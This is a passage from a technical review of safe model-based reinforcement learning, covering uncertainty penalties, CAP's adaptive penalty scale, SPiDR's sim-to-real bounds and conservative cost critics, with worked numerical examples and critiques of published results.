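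Better constants would help only a little. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses a standard bound on observed frequencies that gives a total variation distance of 0.51 in this example instead of 0.89. This bound reduces the 640,000 visits to about 214,000.

The theorem also wrongly equates D with total variation. It takes F to be all functions with values between −1 and 1, which makes D twice the total variation. For the sliding robot, the function that is 1 in the hazard and −1 on the floor has averages that differ by 0.4, whereas the total variation is 0.2. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) obtains total variation from functions whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. The error is harmless in CAP as long as costs aren't negative, because V then lies between 0 and β and the gap at each step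 is at most β times the total variation. If costs could be negative, V could range from −β to β and the penalty would have to double. *MOPO* makes the same error and allows negative rewards, so its bound needs the factor of two.

The bound is loose mostly because of β. The sliding robot's hidden cost of 1.6 is the total variation, 0.2, times the difference between the two future costs, 10 and 2. With β = 100, the bound allows for a hidden cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The bound treats any wrong prediction as if it could turn a future without cost into one with the maximum cost at every step, but most errors move the robot to a state with a similar expected future cost.

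### A tuned scale in place of the theorem

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's penalty can be so large that the penalised problem has no solution. In the grid experiments they instead used κ/√n(s, a), where κ is a penalty scale that CAP adjusts using feedback from real costs. On this grid the theorem's u is 8.9/√n(s, a), even before it is multiplied by γβ, while the fixed values of κ they tried for comparison were at most 0.1. The agents collected 15,000 steps in total, or about 59 visits per pair, at which u is 1.16 and exceeds the largest possible total variation. CAP didn't violate the constraint in any of 100 random grids, which supports making the penalty shrink as visits accumulate but doesn't test the theorem.

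In continuous environments, where counting isn't possible, CAP adds κu(s, a) to the predicted cost, where u is a heuristic measure of uncertainty. For physical states, u is MOPO's measure of predicted noise. For images, it is latent disagreement, which Ma and colleagues multiplied by 10,000 to bring it to a similar scale. When costs are either 0 or 1, CAP's cost network instead outputs a score that is positive if the predicted probability of a cost is above 50%, and CAP adds the uncertainty to this score before checking its sign. With an uncertainty of 2, for example, CAP counts a step as unsafe if its predicted probability of a cost exceeds 12%.

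The constrained cross-entropy method then uses the penalised costs to plan, sampling and refining action sequences much as MPPI does. In the version for physical states, it tries 500 sequences of 30 steps in each of five rounds. If at least 50 of them meet the cost limit, it keeps the 50 with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the 50 with the lowest penalised cost, to reduce both cost and uncertainty.

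The proof no longer applies, because nothing ensures that κu is at least γβD. *MOPO* therefore recommends a larger scale than in theory if the heuristic underestimates the error, and a smaller one if the heuristic overestimates it. For most of its datasets, *MOPO* compared scales of 1 and 5 and reported the better result. This is a reasonable way to choose a scale for reward, but comparing scales for cost in the real environment means running the policies that turn out to be unsafe.

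A heuristic penalty can still perform nearly as well as an ideal one. *MOPO* compared its penalty with one based on the true prediction error, which only a simulator can supply. The task was to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, jump, using only data from running. The average return was 3,819 with the true error, 4,017 with predicted noise and 3,577 with ensemble disagreement. Without a penalty, returns averaged −981 and varied enormously. When the task was to run, which the data already covered, a heuristic penalty made almost no difference. Returns were about 6,400 with or without it, compared with 6,984 with the true error. However, these returns measure reward, and a penalty that ranks policies well can still be too small to keep cost within a budget.

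*Learning from World Feedback* found that uncertainty penalties increased collisions, and it objects to the heuristic on structural grounds. In its navigation tasks, uncertainty about the next state is high in open space, but collisions happen at the sharp edges of obstacles, so a planner that avoids uncertainty follows paths unrelated to where the obstacles are. Step 2 of the lemma's proof weighs each error by its effect on future cost, which gives an error in open space almost no weight. Step 4 loses this information by replacing that effect with the worst case, so an error in open space counts as much as one beside an obstacle.

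### SPiDR and the gap between simulator and reality

Total variation is a poor measure of model error for robots. If a deterministic model predicts a position 1 mm from the true one, the two distributions don't overlap and the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of 10 metres. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 1 mm.

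As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use this distance to train policies that must be safe the first time they run on a real robot. Their models are not learned. They come from domain randomisation, a common technique that trains one policy in many simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or motor strength. If p̂ᵢ is a randomly chosen simulator and Wᵢ(s, a) its Wasserstein distance from reality, their version of the lemma is

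C(π, p) ≤ average over i of { C(π, p̂ᵢ) + γL · E_p̂ᵢ[Σₜ γᵗ Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] }

The constant L, which replaces β, is the most that the expected future cost V can change per unit of distance. If V changes by at most 5 per metre, an error of 1 mm adds at most 0.005, so small errors now have small penalties. This version assumes that V has no jumps, but V can jump at the edge of a table or a hazard. *MOPO* considered this version too but preferred total variation, because the assumption is generally impossible to verify.

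The per-step penalty in As and colleagues' paper contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). This makes the penalty more conservative but has no practical effect, since they tune the scale anyway. They can't compute Wᵢ without the real dynamics, so they use the disagreement between simulators instead. At each step of a rollout, n simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The penalty is λυ(s, a), where υ is the variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state. The rest of the training is unchanged.

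A further theorem relates this penalty to the true error. With high probability, W is at most

C₁υ + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators grows, but C₂ε doesn't, because ε measures how far reality is from the whole family of simulators. As a result, λυ covers the error only if ε is small. The proof also requires the simulators' predictions to differ by some minimum amount everywhere. Without this requirement, υ could be close to zero while every simulator was wrong in the same way. The constants depend on the number of states, so the result strictly applies only to finite state spaces, whereas a robot's state space is continuous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) derives a scale for continuous states under different assumptions.

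*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead handles the remaining mismatch by estimating a compact description of the real system from real data. It proves that the real cost is at most the budget plus a constant times the error in that description. With little data, the policy may exceed the budget, but by a limited amount.

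Domain randomisation alone offers no such protection, as a small example from As and colleagues shows. In every simulator, one action leads with probability 0.6 to a state that gives both reward and cost, but the real probability is 0.7. The alternative does so with probability 0.5 in the simulators. With γ = 0.9 and a cost budget of 5.4, the first action exactly meets the budget in simulation and earns the most reward, so the agent chooses it, but its real cost is 6.3.

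The same thing happened on real robots. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and for the four-legged Unitree Go1, which had to follow movement commands without pushing its joints beyond 75% of their limits. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. Policies from plain domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the robot. On the car, SPiDR's policies got more reward than those from domain randomisation because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal. RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe reinforcement learning, completed 12% of its trials on the Go1 without falling, while SPiDR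 completed all of its own. RAMU trained in a single simulator, though, which may explain much of the difference.

Two simpler remedies failed on the car. In simulated tests, extending the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. Training with a smaller budget, of 7.5 or even 0, lowered the cost on the real car but not to the required level, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met a budget of zero. A smaller budget also applies the same margin everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate.

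In six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR met the budget every time and domain randomisation never did. In one of them, a simulated version of the race car, the training simulators all ignored the forces between tyre and road. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an omission they all share, and the same is true of an ensemble, yet SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. This is probably because the penalty discourages forceful driving in general. For a pole balanced on a cart, As and colleagues found that disagreement grew with the strength of the action. They also checked that the average penalty exceeded the hidden cost in all six tasks, although only barely for a walking humanoid. The check covers the policies that training produced, while the theorem requires the penalty to be large enough for every policy.

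The method needs little extra computation. On three tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of simulators from 1 to 128. Eight were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. Training a policy to balance a pole from camera images took 33 minutes instead of 30.

To choose the scale λ, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of υ in simulation and pick a range of λ for which the penalty is about as large as the highest cost of a step. They then run the policy with the largest λ on the real robot and lower λ until the real cost approaches the budget. On the race car they tried values from 45 to 65, and 45 was enough. The first run is safe only if the largest value is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator.

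## Adjusting the size of the penalty during training

A penalty scale that suits one model may be useless for another. RWM-U's robot collided at a scale of 0.5 and stood still at 2. Even for a single model, the right scale changes as data come in. Ma and colleagues argue that a scale fixed throughout training will at some point be too small to keep the agent safe or large enough to discourage exploration.

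The size of the penalty is also hard to set because the uncertainty estimates can be on the wrong scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested RWM-U's released world model on recorded motion of the ANYmal robot. Ensemble disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 4.6% did. One cause is that RWM-U follows a single averaged path. When each network continued from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The correction needed also depends on how far ahead the model predicts, so no single scaling factor is right for a whole rollout. Singh did not train any policies, so the effect on safety is unknown.

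### CAP's update rule

CAP adjusts its scale κ after every episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the real cost of the episode, d is the budget, and α is a learning rate. The agent becomes more cautious after an episode over budget and less cautious after one under budget. CAP's κ can change between episodes, but all steps of a rollout use the same value.

Ma and colleagues call this a proportional-integral controller, which adds a multiple of the current error, Ĉ − d, to a multiple of the sum of all errors so far. The printed rule is only an integral controller, because as long as κ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) also classify the identical update for a Lagrange multiplier as integral control in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

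Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.02 and κ starts at 1. The last column below shows what κ would be with a proportional term of 0.02 times the latest error. Both columns use the same costs, although in practice the costs would depend on κ.

| Episode | Observed cost | Error | κ, printed rule | κ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
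| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Under the printed rule, κ is higher after the third episode, which met the budget, than after the first, which exceeded it by 20. κ therefore lags behind cost, which can make cost swing above and below the budget. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried when they adjusted the Lagrange multiplier by integral control. Adding a proportional term damped the swings. A much higher learning rate also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and reward fell. A third term, which responds to rising cost, could act before cost reached the budget.

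CAP's larger experiments didn't use the printed rule exactly. The list of settings gives Adam as the optimiser for κ, and Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent errors. Its first step equals the learning rate whatever the size of the error. On HalfCheetah, where the learning rate was 0.1, a first episode that went over budget by 1 would therefore raise κ as much as one that went over by 100. Adam also averages recent errors, which adds to the lag.

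### How κ differs from a Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrange multiplier λ has nearly the same update as κ but a different effect. An agent that used both would maximise

R − λ(C + κU − d)

where R, C and U are the predicted reward, cost and uncertainty of a policy, each added up over the rollout. Raising κ increases the predicted cost of uncertain policies only. Raising λ makes all predicted cost count for more against reward.

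For example, an agent might choose between two routes with equal reward and a cost budget of 25. The familiar route has a predicted cost of 20 and no uncertainty. The unexplored route has a predicted cost of 10, an uncertainty of 8 and a real cost of 40. With κ at 0, the agent takes the unexplored route and exceeds the budget. If λ rises in response, the agent's preference for that route strengthens, because its predicted cost is lower. Raising κ solves the problem by increasing the unexplored route's penalised cost, which equals the familiar route's at κ = 1.25 and exceeds the budget above κ = 1.875.

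In other cases, only increasing λ helps. If every network in the ensemble underestimates the size of a hazard by the same amount, U is zero and no value of κ changes the prediction. A larger λ can still keep the robot further from the hazard if the model predicts some cost near it.

CAP needs no Lagrange multiplier because its planner checks each action sequence against the budget directly. However, the CAP code in OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates the penalty scale with the library's general Lagrange multiplier class and logs it as a Lagrange multiplier, so the names in the code can be misleading.

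If κ and λ both adapt to the observed cost, a single violation raises the weight on uncertainty through both of them. That weight is λκ, so when both double, it quadruples, while the weight on predicted cost only doubles. The weight on uncertainty falls just as steeply after a few safe episodes. The observed cost also doesn't show whether the model underestimated the cost or the agent accepted a cost the model had predicted. Updating κ from the gap between observed and predicted cost, and λ from the gap between observed cost and the budget, could separate these two cases.

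Existing methods avoid the conflict in other ways. MUARL gives uncertainty its own constraint and multiplier. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) adapts only λ. Its agent has no world model, but it measures uncertainty as the disagreement among five cost critics and adds this, with a fixed weight, to the cost term that λ multiplies. The controller for λ has all three of Stooke's terms, and it stops adding up errors while λ is at its upper or lower limit, so that λ can recover quickly. In 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing method beat BCPPO on both average reward and average cost in the worst outcomes on any task. But when recent costs have been low enough for λ to fall to zero, the agent ignores uncertainty.

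### The gridworld study

Ma and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed penalty scales on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. Each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction, and each cell had its own random probabilities of giving reward and cost. In each of 30 training iterations, the agent collected 500 samples, updated its model and computed the best policy under the penalised constraint exactly. The cost limit was 0.1. The table gives averages over the grids. A violation is an intermediate policy whose cost exceeded the limit.

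| κ | Return | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive version earned almost as much reward as the agent without a penalty and had no violations. With every fixed scale, the agent met the limit on average but exceeded it on some grids, which supports the argument that no single value can suit every grid.

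The study provides less evidence about feedback, because the adaptive version also chose its starting κ more carefully. It tried κ = 10 and halved it until the penalised problem had a solution, so in each grid it began within a factor of two of the most cautious scale that allowed any policy. The fixed scales were set without this search. A fairer comparison would have kept κ at that starting value or lowered it on a preset schedule. If the agent never exceeds the limit and measures its cost exactly, the rule can only lower κ, so the grids mainly tested how CAP relaxes from a cautious start and provided little evidence of how it recovers from harm.

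The appendix reports that in the first iteration CAP earned more on average than the best feasible policy, and explains that the first policy may break the constraint. No feasible policy can earn more than the best one, so either some first policies were unsafe but missing from the count of violations, or the reported returns were noisy estimates.

### Fixed scales on HalfCheetah and Car-Racing

The larger experiments show a trade-off between reward and safety. HalfCheetah had to run without exceeding a speed-based cost limit of 152. In Car-Racing, the agent saw only images, each step in which a wheel skidded added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 0. Training lasted 100 episodes for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes, while the violation count includes every episode that exceeded the limit.

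| Task | κ | Return | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| | 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| | 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| | 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| Car-Racing | Adaptive | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| | 1 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| | 0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| | 0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

With κ at 10, the agents learned almost nothing in either task. With κ at 0.1 or 0, they broke the limit in most episodes. Ma and colleagues write that the adaptive scale had far fewer violations, but this is true only compared with the low fixed values. A fixed κ of 1 had fewer violations than the adaptive scale in both tasks, but its return was 25% lower on HalfCheetah and 71% lower in Car-Racing. The adaptive rule also saved the designers from finding a good value by trial, which in a real environment would mean running policies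 like those with κ = 0.1.

In Car-Racing, κ never falls, because no episode has a cost below 0 and the error is therefore never negative. κ started at 0.1, a value that led to 149 violations when it was held fixed. Many of the 93 violations probably occurred before κ had risen far enough.

### What the rule still guarantees

CAP's feasibility theorem requires the penalty to cover the model's error for every policy. The adaptive rule does not ensure this, because it lowers κ whenever an episode's cost is below the budget and settles only when the real cost is about equal to the budget. If the penalised constraint is also tight at that point, the total penalty is just large enough to offset the cost that the model misses for the current policy. The next policy may exploit a larger error, and κ will rise only after the agent has incurred the resulting cost.

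The cost of a single episode is also a noisy estimate of expected cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the same kind of update to a Lagrange multiplier after deployment, describes an episode's cost as a one-sample estimate. Suppose a policy has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 600 in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, over the budget of 25. With α = 0.02, each episode without cost lowers κ by 0.5, so ten in a row take it from 5 to 0. There is a 60% chance that the first ten episodes have no cost, in which case the agent would remove its whole margin before its first costly episode, even though the policy's expected cost is over the budget.

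What survives is a bound on average cost over the whole of training. Adding up the updates over T episodes gives

average observed cost ≤ d + (κ_end − κ_start)/(αT)

The floor at zero can only raise κ, so it doesn't break the inequality. If κ has a ceiling, the last term shrinks towards zero as training goes on. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves that a ceiling exists if the agent is "eventually safe", meaning that enough caution, kept up for a set number of rounds, brings the average loss down to the target. The proof doesn't require an accurate model.

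Suppose every episode with κ at 5 or more stays within the budget of 25, and no episode costs more than 1,000. Only an episode that starts with κ below 5 can raise it, and by less than 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so κ never reaches 25. If κ starts at 1, the total cost exceeds the total budget by at most (25 − 1)/0.02 = 1,200, however long training lasts. The average cost per episode is therefore at most 37 after 100 episodes and 26.2 after 1,000. This limits the cost rate but still allows a single episode to cost 1,000. The bound applies only to the printed rule, because Adam's steps aren't proportional to the errors, so the change in κ no longer determines the total cost above budget.

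More caution does not always make the agent safer. In *Learning from World Feedback*, a larger weight on uncertainty led to more collisions. An adaptive rule that raises the weight in response to collisions would then cause more of them. According to the paper, this finding is limited to tasks where the agent can't observe everything and cost changes abruptly, and uncertainty penalties should work better elsewhere.

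### Adapting before harm occurs

Several later methods adjust caution using prediction errors, which an agent can observe without having an accident. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible next states and evaluates an action by the worst state in the set. The filter therefore becomes more cautious as soon as predictions get worse, even if no cost has occurred. However, recent errors may be a poor guide to future ones. If a robot has crossed a long stretch of familiar floor, the set of plausible states will be small when it meets its first unfamiliar hazard.

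Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the width of an error interval with a rule much like CAP's. The interval widens when an outcome falls outside it and narrows otherwise, until the share of misses reaches a chosen level. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses such intervals for a safety constraint while the agent learns. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) does the same to correct a fast approximation of a Gaussian process, which usually underestimates uncertainty. A miss need not cause harm, so the agent can get this feedback more safely than CAP's. But the share of misses is right only on average, and the misses could cluster in dangerous states.

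Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the level of caution before the new policy acts. They start from a policy known to be safe and limit how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action. They use data from the safe policy to estimate how much risk each limit would allow. They start with a strict limit and loosen it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, because picking the loosest limit that looks safe would favour underestimates of risk. This keeps expected risk within the tolerance from the first deployment, even with limited data. Their experiments included medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, but no robot control. The method also needs a safe policy to begin with, whereas CAP starts from random actions.

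## Pessimism about dynamics, cost predictions or cost values

The designer of a pessimistic agent must decide how much caution to add and where. An agent can underestimate total cost because of an error in the predicted next state, the predicted cost of that state, or the cost critic's value. The designer can add caution at any of these points, but at each one it is sometimes redundant.

| Where caution enters | Error it guards against | When it is redundant |
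|---|---|---|
| Predicted next state | The robot ends up somewhere else | The dynamics are known, or the agent learns cost values from real steps without a model |
| Predicted cost of a state | A harmful state looks safe | The cost function is known |
| Estimated total future cost | The critic's value is too low | Rollouts last the whole episode, or the agent computes values exactly |

In the SPiDR experiments, the Go1 robot incurred a cost for pushing its joints too far. An agent can calculate that cost from the predicted joint positions, so adding a margin for errors in predicted cost would lower reward without making the robot safer. A robot that must recognise hazards in camera images can't calculate its cost this way. In CAP's grid experiments, the agent computed its policies exactly from the model, so it had no critic error to guard against.

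### The worst model over a trajectory or at each step

When several dynamics models are plausible, an agent can evaluate a policy under the worst of them, but "worst" can mean two things. Suppose model A predicts that a robot drifts left and clips a hazard in its first step, at a cost of 0.6, while model B predicts that it drifts right and clips a different hazard in its second step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
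|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Higher cost at each step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With a budget of 0.8, the policy passes if the agent takes the worst total, 0.6, and fails if it adds up the worst cost at each step, 1.2. In general,

maxᵢ Σₜ cᵢ,ₜ ≤ Σₜ maxᵢ cᵢ,ₜ

where cᵢ,ₜ is the cost that model i predicts at step t. If costs aren't negative, the right side can exceed the left by a factor of up to the number of models, so five models could turn a worst total of 10 into 50.

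If either A or B is correct, the true cost is 0.6, and the worst total already covers it. A cost of 1.2 would mean that the robot hits both hazards, which neither model predicts. The extra margin could still be useful if both models are partly wrong, but its size is not tied to the size of their errors. LAMBDA uses the highest total among its posterior samples, and SBSRL, a method from 2026, requires a policy to meet the budget in every sampled model. Both therefore apply the worst case to whole trajectories.

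The distinction disappears for some sets of models. Wendl and colleagues' agent, SOOPER, considers every model whose predictions lie within a stated error bound at each state and action. The bound applies separately at each one, so the set includes a model with the worst allowed error in every state. A proof about the lowest plausible reward relies on this property to use the worst next state at each step. But such a set ignores correlations between errors in different states. For example, a robot with worn tyres slides too far everywhere, whereas the set also includes a model in which the robot slides too far only when a hazard lies ahead. An ensemble can preserve these correlations because each network makes predictions for all states.

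The two approaches also differ in computation. Finding the worst total cost in an ensemble takes one rollout per network. Wendl and colleagues consider a much larger set of models and describe searching it for the worst one as intractable, so they instead add an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost.

### The robust cross-entropy method

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies the stepwise worst case to planning in Safety Gym. The ensemble has four or five networks, each trained on 80% of the data. At every real step, the planner samples and refines action sequences much as CAP's does, in up to about eight rounds of 500 sequences, each eight actions long. It runs each sequence through every network, and each network continues from its own predictions. The planner averages the predicted reward over the networks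 but takes the highest predicted cost at each step. It then keeps up to 12 sequences for the next round, choosing only from those with no predicted cost if there are any.

The estimated cost of a sequence is

Σₜ 0.4ᵗ · maxᵢ c(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

where sᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the state that network i predicts and c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The planner demands a cost of zero, and with that budget the stepwise and whole-trajectory versions accept exactly the same sequences. Either total is zero only if no network predicts a violation at any step. The choice between them affects only the ranking when no sequence looks safe. In that case the factor of 0.4 probably matters more. A violation at the next step counts as 1, while violations at all seven later steps add up to 0.67, so the planner puts harm off and hopes to find a way out when it replans.

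Liu and colleagues compared the method with two planners that used the same models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for each violation. One refined its action sequences over several rounds, and the other chose the best of 5,000 random sequences. The table gives average violations in the first 10,000 training steps over three runs. Level 2 has more obstacles.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Refined search with penalty | Random search with penalty |
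|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust method earned slightly less reward. It greatly reduced harm, but this doesn't show that pessimism was the cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the planner chooses which sequences to keep. Near a hazard, most sampled sequences may be unsafe, and a planner that always keeps 12 of them moves its Gaussian towards the unsafe ones. The robust method discards unsafe sequences first. A test of pessimism would keep this filter and replace the highest cost with the average.

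The method is also pessimistic only about the dynamics. All the networks share one cost classifier, so a hazard that the classifier misses has no cost in any of the rollouts. The plan ends after eight steps and there is no cost critic, so the agent can't foresee harm beyond that point. Liu and colleagues suggested a longer-term measure of risk as future work.

### Uncertainty about the cost of a state

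SOOPER's main theorems assume a known cost function, so they need a penalty only for errors in the dynamics. An appendix extends the argument to learned costs. Let ĉ be the predicted cost of a step, u_c the cost model's uncertainty and u_f the uncertainty about the next state. If the true cost is always within βu_c of the prediction, it is at most ĉ + βu_c. The agent can therefore use this upper limit in place of the true cost and add the dynamics penalty as before:

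penalised cost = ĉ + βu_c + κu_f

The two terms cover different errors. If the model predicts exactly where the robot will stop, but its training data contains no objects of the kind found there, u_f is zero and only βu_c adds caution.

Errors in the next state need a much larger scale, because they can change the cost of every later step, while an error in one step's predicted cost counts once. The theory sets

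κ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/s

where n is the number of state variables, s is the standard deviation of the environment's noise, and C is at least the highest cost of a step. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, κ is 5,940. The factor γ/(1 − γ), which accounts for later steps, contributes 99 of this.

Wendl and colleagues also give a more compact version, which multiplies the combined uncertainty, √(u_f² + u_c²), by κ + β. This version is valid but can be far more cautious than the one with separate terms. If u_f is 0 and u_c is 0.05, the separate terms add 0.1 to the cost of a step, while the compact version adds 297. An agent with a learned cost function should therefore use a separate term for each uncertainty.

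The extension requires both the cost function and the dynamics to be smooth. Safety Gym's costs don't meet this condition, because they jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. A model fitted to smooth functions is also least reliable at such edges, where a small error can change whether it predicts that a step is safe.

### Why learned cost values are too low

A cost critic can underestimate future cost even if the predicted states and costs are perfect. The reason is that it learns by bootstrapping, which means that it trains towards a target containing one of its own estimates:

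target = c + γQ(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate of total future cost after action a′ in the next state s′. When an agent is over budget, it looks for actions that lower the estimated cost, so random errors in the critic's estimates bias the lowest estimate downwards. The same selection effect makes unsafe policies appear safe under an unbiased model.

Bootstrapping compounds this effect. If selection lowers the next state's estimated cost value by m at every update, the critic's estimate settles γm/(1 − γ) below the true value. With m = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the gap is 9.9. An agent within its budget still favours rewarding actions that appear to fit the budget, including those whose cost the critic underestimates, even though it isn't trying to minimise cost.

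*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias in two model-free methods, Stooke's Lagrangian controller and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The paper compared the critics' values with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments. Neither has a world model, so errors in predicted dynamics can't explain the result.

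Pessimism about cost values can correct this bias directly, unlike pessimism about dynamics or predicted costs. It raises the final estimate whether costs were underestimated because of bootstrapping, the predicted costs or the predicted states. However, critics that all train on rollouts from the same world model may share its errors, and a margin based on their disagreement would not account for these shared errors.

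### Conservative safety critics

One way to raise cost values is to change how the critic trains. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. To the usual squared error, they added the term

α · (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the current policy's actions)

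Minimising this term raises the values of actions that the policy now prefers and lowers those of recorded actions. If the critic can fit each state and action separately, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + α · (π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1)

where y is the ordinary target, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and π_D(a|s) is the share of a among the actions recorded in that state.

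Suppose α is 0.05 and the robot can take a shortcut or a detour. The policy takes the shortcut 60% of the time, but only 20% of the recorded actions are shortcuts. The shortcut's cost value rises by 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.10, and the detour's falls by 0.025. Averaged over the policy's choices, the cost value rises by 0.05. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy as a whole, though not about every action. Its margin depends on how much the policy differs from the data, not on epistemic uncertainty. An action that the agent has tried thousands of times still gets a margin if the policy begins to choose it more often than it appears in the data, and the margin vanishes once the policy matches the data.

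The agent also uses the critic to screen its actions, in practice by drawing 100 from its policy and carrying out the one with the lowest estimated probability of failure. Choosing the lowest estimate makes underestimation more likely, since the lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors lies on average 2.5 standard deviations below zero. Errors for similar actions are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the critic's margin still has to offset it.

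Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. Apart from sampling error, it is

χ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where χ is the allowed probability, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits the change in policy, and ε is the largest average change in failure value that the new policy causes in any state. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε. The overestimate cancels it only if Δ is at least 14 times ε. A much larger overestimate would satisfy the bound easily, but then no action would look safe enough to try.

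In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier ones, with similar or better reward. One alternative, which measured epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 safety critics, also came close to zero failures per episode, but later in training. This favours the conservative critic over an ensemble. However, changing α, which sets the size of the margin, from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference to performance, so screening actions may account for much of the benefit. The agent also failed early in training when the allowed probability of failure was zero, because the critic was still inaccurate. Failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

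In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to learning from a fixed dataset. A generative network proposes actions, and a classifier identifies any that are unsafe or unlike those in the dataset. Training then raises the cost values of these actions and lowers their reward values.

### The highest of several cost critics

A simpler option is to train several cost critics and use their highest estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimate with the agent's remaining cost budget. An action whose estimated cost exceeds that budget by 2 keeps only e⁻², or about 14%, of its usual weight when the agent chooses.

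How many critics the agent needs depends on how many actions it compares. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and every critic's error for every action is independent and normally distributed. The agent picks the action with the lowest pessimistic value. On average, that value differs from the true cost as follows:

| Critics | Average error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.54 |
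| 2 | −0.67 |
| 5 | +0.19 |

If the critics' errors are independent, two critics remove over half of the underestimation and five remove all of it. Real critics share training data, so their errors are correlated and the correction is weaker. In two navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues found that using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The maximum doesn't remove errors in the world model either. Kwon and colleagues show that the margin between the remaining budget and the estimated cost can shrink from one step to the next by the sum of two errors. The first is the amount by which the critic's value falls short of the next cost plus the critic's estimate of the costs after that. The second is the error in the predicted latent state, multiplied by how sharply the critic's value changes with the state.

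### A memory of costly states

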